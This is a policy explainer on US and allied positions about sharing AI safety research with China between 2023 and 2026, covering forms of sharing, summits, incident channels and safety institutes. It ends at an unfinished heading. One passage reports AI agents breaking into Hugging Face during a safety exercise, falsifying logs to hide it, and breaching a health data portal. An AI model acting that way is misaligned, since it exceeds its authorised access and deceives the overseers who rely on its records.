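# Sharing AI safety research with China: official positions and expert proposals, 2023 to 2026

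## What sharing AI safety research can mean

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and testable. Since 2023, governments, scientists and companies have disagreed about whether the United States and its allies should share this research with China, the other leading AI power. An unsafe Chinese system could harm Americans, because an accident or a weapon that begins with software in one country can spread to others. But knowledge that makes a Chinese system safer may also make it more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, says that Washington may want China's AI to be safer for America's own protection, but has to take care not to advance China's technology in the process.

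Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from the word "sharing", which can mean anything from signing a declaration to handing over a laboratory's unpublished method. A person can favour one of these and oppose the other.

### The research itself

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters score highly. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, including whether it has dangerous abilities. In one test that the British government's AI Security Institute runs, a model attacks a simulated corporate network and the testers count how many of 32 steps it completes. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers hope to use it, for example, as evidence that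 a system is safe enough for its intended job. Verification covers methods for checking another party's claims about its AI systems, chips or training runs, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model.

Evaluating a model means finding out something new about it, while verification means confirming or refuting a specific claim. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with training data. An evaluator tries to discover what data went into a model. A verifier starts with a model, a dataset and the developer's claim that the model was trained on that dataset, then checks the claim. The difference matters between rivals because they can agree in advance which claims may be checked and keep everything else closed.

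Much safety research is dual use, meaning that the same technique can make a system safer and also make it more capable or more useful for hostile ends. RLHF can steer a model towards freedom and equality, but RAND points out that it can equally steer one towards Communist Party ideology. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often safety work has this second use and how much it matters.

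Two more terms, coordination and collaboration, need defining because scholars use them inconsistently. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as acknowledging shared views or pursuing agreed goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration as doing the work jointly. For example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI in 2024, and the American and British safety institutes collaborated when they tested models together.

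### Six forms of sharing

Sharing can take at least six forms. They run roughly from least to most revealing, based on how much China would learn that it could not have read anyway.

By that measure, open publication reveals nothing extra, although a published technique may be very valuable. Published work goes to everyone at once, and nobody has to decide about China in particular. The British institute's software for running evaluations, *Inspect*, is as available to a laboratory in Beijing as to one in Boston. American and Chinese scientists also write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

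When governments or groups of scientists issue statements of shared concern, they disclose what worries them but very little technical information. Two such statements involving China and the United States required no one to explain a technique. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which called for international cooperation on AI risks, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

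Exchanges of risk-management and testing practices go further, covering how an organisation decides that a system is too dangerous to release and what it does next. The British institute hosted a conference on the safety frameworks that leading developers have written for this purpose. The United States and China could compare the American government's AI Risk Management Framework with a Chinese industry alliance's risk management system, both of which RAND mentions. They could also discuss "red lines", thresholds at which a system's dangerous behaviour would call for a stronger response. Describing how a company organises its testing gives away less than sharing the test itself, since developers could use the questions in a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

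Whoever sends an incident notice reveals to the other side that a particular system has failed, and perhaps how. RAND groups incident reporting with risk management as a lower-risk subject, which is fair for discussions of how to design a reporting scheme. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn from Chinese experience. Sending an actual notice is more sensitive, because the system's owner might have preferred to keep the failure quiet. The incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026, as Axios reported, belongs to this more sensitive category. For any such channel to work, the parties have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and who receives which details.

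Joint testing or joint research gives each side a view of the other's methods, and often access to its systems. In July 2026, for example, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without China's participation. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The public cannot use those versions. Britain and the United States are allies, and few governments would give a rival that kind of access. But rivals have done sensitive technical work together before. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked on methods for verifying nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment.

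Sharing unpublished techniques reveals the most. Here, too, the usual precedent is nuclear. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI equivalent might be a reliable method for stopping a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that explaining the method did not also disclose commercial or military secrets.

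In principle, nobody needs an American export licence to publish a paper, sign a scientists' statement in a private capacity or compare safety frameworks that are already public. Sharing unpublished material, such as a private test set, the technical details behind an incident, the working data of a joint project or a training method, may require one, depending on the item, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department keeps a Commerce Control List of items subject to its export controls, and an Entity List of foreign organisations to which controlled items may not be sent without a licence. Universities add their own checks. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance under which researchers look into a collaborator's military links and compare names with sanctions lists. Transfers of unpublished techniques are therefore the most likely to need permission, followed by joint research.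 Official talks and notices between governments need political approval rather than a licence, and secrecy rules may apply whenever a test relates to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Sharing AI safety research can mean discussing risks, exchanging testing practices or handing over unpublished techniques. Many statements that sound like support for sharing endorse only discussion of risks.

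### Who takes part

Governments sign declarations, issue licences and hold official talks. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and talks between experts without official authority Track II. The American and Chinese governments held a Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on a new dialogue in September 2026. The best-known Track II series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements. Track II participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that officials are not ready to propose. At the IDAIS meeting in Venice, participants identified verification as a subject the two sides might work on together.

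AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes it as industry's main point of contact in the American government for testing commercial AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI can do this research without sharing anything with Chinese researchers. China had no official national institute of this kind in January 2025, although RAND noted that several Chinese institutions were doing similar work and that senior staff at some of them supported international cooperation.

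Think tanks and university centres, including RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, have written most of the detailed proposals. Several of the researchers who wrote the Bucknall study, which sorts the dangers of cooperating with a rival into four kinds, work at the Oxford initiative. AI companies build the most advanced models, so they hold many of the unpublished techniques that others propose to share or protect. The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and modify them, while the American companies keep their best models closed.

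### How close Chinese models are to American ones

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

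Epoch AI's 2026 estimate compares open models with closed ones, which is only a proxy for comparing China with the United States. Its direct comparison of the two countries found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, but included no models from after December 2025. Epoch AI also warns that the 2026 estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

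American government testers have reached similar or slightly larger estimates. CAISI judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. Barry's later estimate for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concerns Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies make it harder to copy their models' abilities by training other models on their outputs (distillation). Nobody has yet measured a gap of that size on this basis.

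A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. In the joint British and American test of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

Every position on sharing assumes something about how soon Chinese researchers would find the same techniques themselves. If they would soon find most of them, withholding the techniques would delay them only briefly. RAND accepts that they probably will find them eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could be valuable, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

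### The main positions

Some scientists and policy researchers regard safety research as a global public good and want to share it widely. Others would share little or nothing with a strategic rival. A third group would share certain kinds of research, such as work on verification, and withhold the rest. American policy shifted between the Biden and Trump administrations, and allied governments have not always followed it. Some AI company leaders want both safety talks with China and strict limits on the chips it can buy.

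## The US government's position from Biden to Trump

Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both agreed with Xi Jinping to talk about the dangers of AI. Biden's officials held one round of talks with their Chinese counterparts, in Geneva in 2024. Trump's administration let those talks lapse in 2025. In 2026 it offered China a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and an exchange of methods for testing new models, which was more than Biden had offered. Neither administration has publicly offered China an unpublished safety technique.

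### Biden's talks about risk

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In its summary of the meeting, the White House reported that both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve AI safety through government talks. China's Foreign Ministry also listed a government dialogue on AI among the results.

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, sounded more ambitious in a January 2024 interview with the Financial Times, in which she said she expected the United States and China to work together on AI safety. She said the two governments would disagree about regulation but might agree on technical and safety standards for AI software. Prabhakar called this collaboration, but agreeing on standards is closer to coordination, because each country can apply them separately. She also didn't describe any joint project or any method that Americans would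 share with China.

Before the Geneva talks of 14 May 2024, American officials told reporters that the meeting would not promote technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, and that American technology controls were not up for negotiation. At the talks, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry, and the two sides exchanged very general descriptions of their approaches to AI safety and risk management.

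Both governments called the discussion constructive, but the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's administration had already adopted this policy for American forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only Xi's agreement was new. Both governments included the agreement in their readouts, so it is better documented than most of their later agreements about AI. It was a statement of shared concern, with no way to verify that either side complied.

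### The science agreement leaves AI out

The United States and China signed a Science and Technology Agreement in 1979 that sets the terms on which their government agencies can do research together. The Biden administration renewed it for five years in December 2024 but narrowed its scope. According to the State Department, the new version covers only basic research and does not help develop critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI in American policy. It also has new provisions on the safety of researchers and on access to each other's data.

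The exclusion closed the most obvious route to official joint research on AI safety. An American agency could perhaps argue that some of the mathematics behind verification is basic research, but a cautious official could cite the exclusion as a reason to refuse. The agreement does not control what university scientists publish, so it had little effect on the many AI papers that Americans and Chinese write together.

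### Trump's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, treats China as a competitor to outpace and proposes no safety talks with it. Its international chapter calls for exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in the bodies that set international rules, and enforcing chip controls more strictly.

The plan directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also calls for the government to look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign systems that Americans might use in critical infrastructure. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he told it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI's stated mandate therefore includes studying Chinese AI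 but not sharing knowledge with China.

The plan supports safety research at home. It calls for work on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, and for a new centre through which American companies and agencies would warn each other of AI security threats. It also encourages developers to release open-weight and open-source models. Open publication was thus the only form of sharing the plan left available to Chinese researchers, and the administration supported it to promote American influence and innovation.

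Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Trump has kept to that position since, including while he was agreeing to talks with Xi.

### The Beijing summit and the argument from strength

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when relations were strained. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the recent quarrels, including a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Afterwards the administration presented the visit mainly as an economic success. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) promised benefits for American workers, farmers and industry, and announced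 that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

Journalists gave slightly different accounts of the result on AI. In the South China Morning Post report *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, Seth (2026) wrote that both countries had agreed to hold formal discussions on AI governance. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. These accounts can both be true if Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue but left its date and agenda open. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary published ten days after the visit, saw the result as bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from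 Stanford's DigiChina, were less confident about the newly announced channels. At this stage Washington was offering to talk about AI risk, much as Biden had at Woodside.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages economic relations with China and shares responsibility for AI policy, said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he told the Economic Club of New York, according to Seth, ranking this above concerns about safety or jobs.

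If Bessent is right, talks with China and restrictions on China support each other, because Beijing is willing to talk when the United States is ahead and becomes less interested as the lead narrows. On this view, giving China a technique that also improved its models would weaken the American position in the talks. Sharing a notice about an accident, or a description of how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities, would weaken it much less.

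Bessent offered no evidence about Chinese motives, and Chinese commentators made the opposite claim. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. History also gives a reason to doubt Bessent's explanation. American and Soviet negotiators began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969, when the Soviet missile force was approaching the size of the American one, so a rival that is catching up may become more willing to talk.

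Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. Unlike Bessent's account, which explains only why China attends the talks, McGuire's explains why both governments keep them modest.

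### How the summer's break-ins changed the case for talking

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise, according to VOA, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

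Before these incidents, American officials talking to China had mostly worried about deliberate misuse, and at Geneva they complained about the Chinese government's use of AI. The Hugging Face agents, which belonged to an American company, broke into another organisation's systems during an exercise that was meant to be contained. If similar agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, investigators in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. An early message explaining that a company had lost control of its agents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. China would have the same reason to send a message if a Chinese system attacked an American target.

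Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point to The Straits Times. He said an incident channel requires only that the two governments recognise they share certain vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. The channel would be most useful in the first stage of a crisis, when neither side knows exactly what has happened or what the other intended.

Before the September summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about such dangers, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The break-ins cannot have caused the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had already discussed it in May. But judging by the timing and Bessent's list of subjects, they probably explain why Washington began to press for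 incident notices in particular.

The same incidents also show how hard a notification system would be to run. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For about a week, the American government could not have learned from OpenAI who was responsible, so if the victim had been Chinese, it would have had no such information from the company to pass on to Beijing.

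Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that threshold.

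Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Notices about research accidents are more awkward to send than notices about attacks. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

Past attempts at direct communication are not encouraging. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. China would also be the injured party in many of the cases an AI channel is meant to handle.

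### The Washington summit in September

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit. Afterwards Bessent announced that an AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and placed them within the trade consultations.

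Trump and Xi approved both ideas in Washington later that week. The main official text is the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with a further meeting by November, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for a machine that surpasses humans.

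Washington was now offering both to discuss risks and to share notices of incidents. The notices were new, as Biden had never agreed on anything similar with Xi. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, and Arab48 reported that the White House had not named the agencies that would run it.

The Chinese government confirmed the main points. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. China also published a list of eight outcomes, including an AI dialogue.

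The American and Chinese accounts differ mostly in vocabulary. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November.

The two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, but they also differed on its purpose and that of the wider relationship. In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement that the Los Angeles Times carried, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that by fairness China meant rejecting a zero-sum contest and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Bessent had argued in June that the talks existed because America had an advantage and intended to keep it.

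On the first day of the talks, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China felt the same, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). By contrast, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

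### An offer to exchange testing practices

Bessent made the administration's most specific offer on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the SI Dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

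This offer to exchange testing practices went beyond what outside experts had predicted. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had told VOA that the most realistic goal for November was to begin a conversation about how each country saw the risks. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation.

Bessent did not say whether "best practices" included the tests themselves and their results, or only how each side organises its tests. American companies already publish much of the latter in their safety frameworks. He also did not say whether CAISI would take part.

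He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He made his offer in one side's prepared remarks, a week before the presidents met, and it stated what he expected.

### Shenzhen and the week after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch carefully. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

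China published its account of the meeting first. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. Xinhua does not quote Trump on the subject. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no safety mechanism. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, interpreted the Chinese text as a joint pledge of greater cooperation on AI. That interpretation goes further than Xinhua's wording, which attributes the call for coordination to Xi alone. Washington had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg's article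 appeared.

American officials gave the other details from memory, in interviews and at a press conference. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

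These are different commitments. The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a program scheduling fuel deliveries. The third could permit both if a person had ordered the operation as a whole. Even the narrowest version goes beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement was in both governments' readouts, whereas the new understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA pointed out. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, a TechRadar report of 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now it is a statement of shared concern that only one side has described in any detail.

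On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump worried aloud that the technology might be "too super", then told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report.

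This is hard to reconcile with what he had told the APEC leaders the day before. Trump may object to rules made by international bodies but not to rules that he and Xi make between themselves. His phrase "the two of us" fits that explanation, as does Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. Or he may not have settled on a policy. Trump was also under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

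It is not clear whether the SI Dialogue met in November, as the White House had promised in September. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI. But Xinhua, Reuters and Bloomberg mentioned no separate session between officials, exchange of testing practices or rules for the incident channel. Unless the presidents' own conversation counts as the November round, there is no public evidence that the governments met their deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

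### Did both administrations draw the same line?

Most of the evidence from 2023 to 2026 fits the view that Biden and Trump both followed a rule of talking to China about AI risk while refusing to transfer technology. However, both parts of that description need correcting.

"Talk about risk" describes Biden's policy fairly well but understates what Trump's administration has offered since September 2026, which includes incident notices and an exchange of testing practices. Trump's administration has used harsher public language about China than Biden's did, yet it has offered a wider range of sharing. It has not yet shown that it delivered any of what it offered, whereas Biden's officials did describe their approach to risk management at a meeting in Geneva.

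Trump has allowed licensed sales to China of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, but not of the best US chips, and he has tightened other controls. These chips can make Chinese models more capable, so "refuse to transfer technology" is too broad a description of his policy.

The evidence that the US government opposed joint research and the sharing of unpublished techniques is stronger for Biden than for Trump. Biden's officials ruled out technical collaboration before the Geneva talks, and the State Department kept AI out of the science agreement. The evidence for Trump is the general direction of the AI Action Plan, Bessent's insistence that the United States must stay ahead, and VOA's report that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead. None of these is specifically about safety techniques.

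For AI talks with China, Biden sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department to meet Chinese diplomats, while Trump has relied on his Treasury secretary, whose counterpart, He Lifeng, handles China's economic policy. Trump's approach gives the talks powerful sponsors on both sides but ties them to negotiations over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily stall because it depends on the same two men.

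Neither government has disclosed a case in which China asked for a particular safety technique and the United States refused. The evidence therefore concerns American policy on AI technology in general, and nobody outside government knows how either administration would have answered a narrow request. After July 2026, a Chinese laboratory might plausibly make such a request, for example by asking how OpenAI now keeps its agents from breaking out of a test.

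## Allied governments and international scientific bodies

America's allies have mostly included China in efforts to summarise the science of AI safety but excluded it from the groups in which governments test models together. Britain set the pattern at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Singapore, a close American partner but not a treaty ally, has departed from this pattern most clearly.

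### Britain invites China to Bletchley Park

The British government confirmed on 19 September 2023 that it had invited China to its AI safety summit, even though police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said China was one of the leading nations in AI. He described British policy as protecting the country's institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with Beijing where that served the national interest, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

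Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a fuller defence a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that AI does not respect borders and that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He added that countries could not work together on the risks until they had a shared understanding of them. This argument supports discussing the dangers with China but does not require Britain to explain how to test for them. But Sunak also promised to make the work of Britain's new AI Safety Institute "available to the world", so China would have access to it through open publication.

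Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him in a letter to reconsider. She wanted Britain to work with allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Her letter also said that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Other British lawmakers asked whether a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

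Truss's doubt about compliance is a weak objection to a declaration that bound nobody to anything specific. The worry about sensitive technology is more serious, and the government seems to have partly shared it, judging by how it arranged the summit's second day.

On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks and to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The declaration lists tools for safety testing separately, among the policies that each country would develop for itself while "collaborating as appropriate". It therefore did not commit China to any firm plan for testing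 models with others.

China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, called for countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. His request covered AI in general, well beyond safety research.

### The second day at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and agreed to collaborate on testing new models. The UK government's summary, *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list China among the countries. The governments planned to work towards common testing methods, explore staff exchanges and, where safe, share their evaluation results with other countries where a model would be in use. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the participating countries "like-minded governments".

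It is unclear whether Britain kept China out of this agreement or China declined to join it. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". But Wu's ministry said he attended that day's leaders' meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023). Britain left him off the list of participants and out of the group photograph. China did not back the testing agreement, and the ministry would not say why.

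Both explanations could be true. Under the agreement, governments test models alongside others "with aligned interests", so Beijing had little reason to endorse the plan even if Britain had offered it the chance.

On the same day, every country at the summit agreed to support an international report on the state of the science, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). China therefore joined the agreement to summarise research but not the one to test models.

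### What the safety institutes share

The ten countries and the EU met again at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 and issued a statement of intent on AI safety science. They list what they might share, including information about models' capabilities and risks, and evaluations and data sets they could exchange or create together (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). They also mention monitoring safety incidents and promoting "research security practices", meaning precautions against research reaching people who would misuse it.

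The next day, a larger group of ministers signed the AI Seoul Summit's broader *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates signed, but China again did not. Because the statement was general, the sensitivity of testing cannot easily explain China's absence.

The Seoul group's plans led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Membership did not simply follow American alliances. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but did not become separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

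China may have been absent from the network simply because it had no official safety institute at the time. But the network also admitted "government mandated offices", so the existing members could probably have found a Chinese participant if they had wanted one.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans to share research results, run joint tests, share findings from members' own evaluations and agree on how to interpret them. Members also plan to share information and technical tools with countries outside the network. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" qualify nearly all of these plans, so no member has to share anything it would prefer to withhold.

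American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes when it should be relying on material it has been given. NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) reports that small differences in method could affect the results. When two institutes get different scores, they need to know whether the models differ or only their own procedures do.

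The exercise revealed much less than members might share in other tests, because Meta had already released the model for anyone to download and none of the three subjects concerned weapons or hacking. Britain and the United States went much further in their test of Kimi K3, which involved American models without their usual safeguards.

After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*; the United States had been the first chair. The network has also narrowed its aims, and explains in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it now concentrates on the science underlying AI evaluation.

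The network of AI safety institutes kept the same ten members when it narrowed its remit to measurement, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). China remained outside, although measurement is less political than safety and the change might have made it easier to admit a rival. The network met again in Seoul and put its best-practice document online, as UK AISI notes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, so Chinese researchers can read the document even though they can't attend as members.

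### The International AI Safety Report

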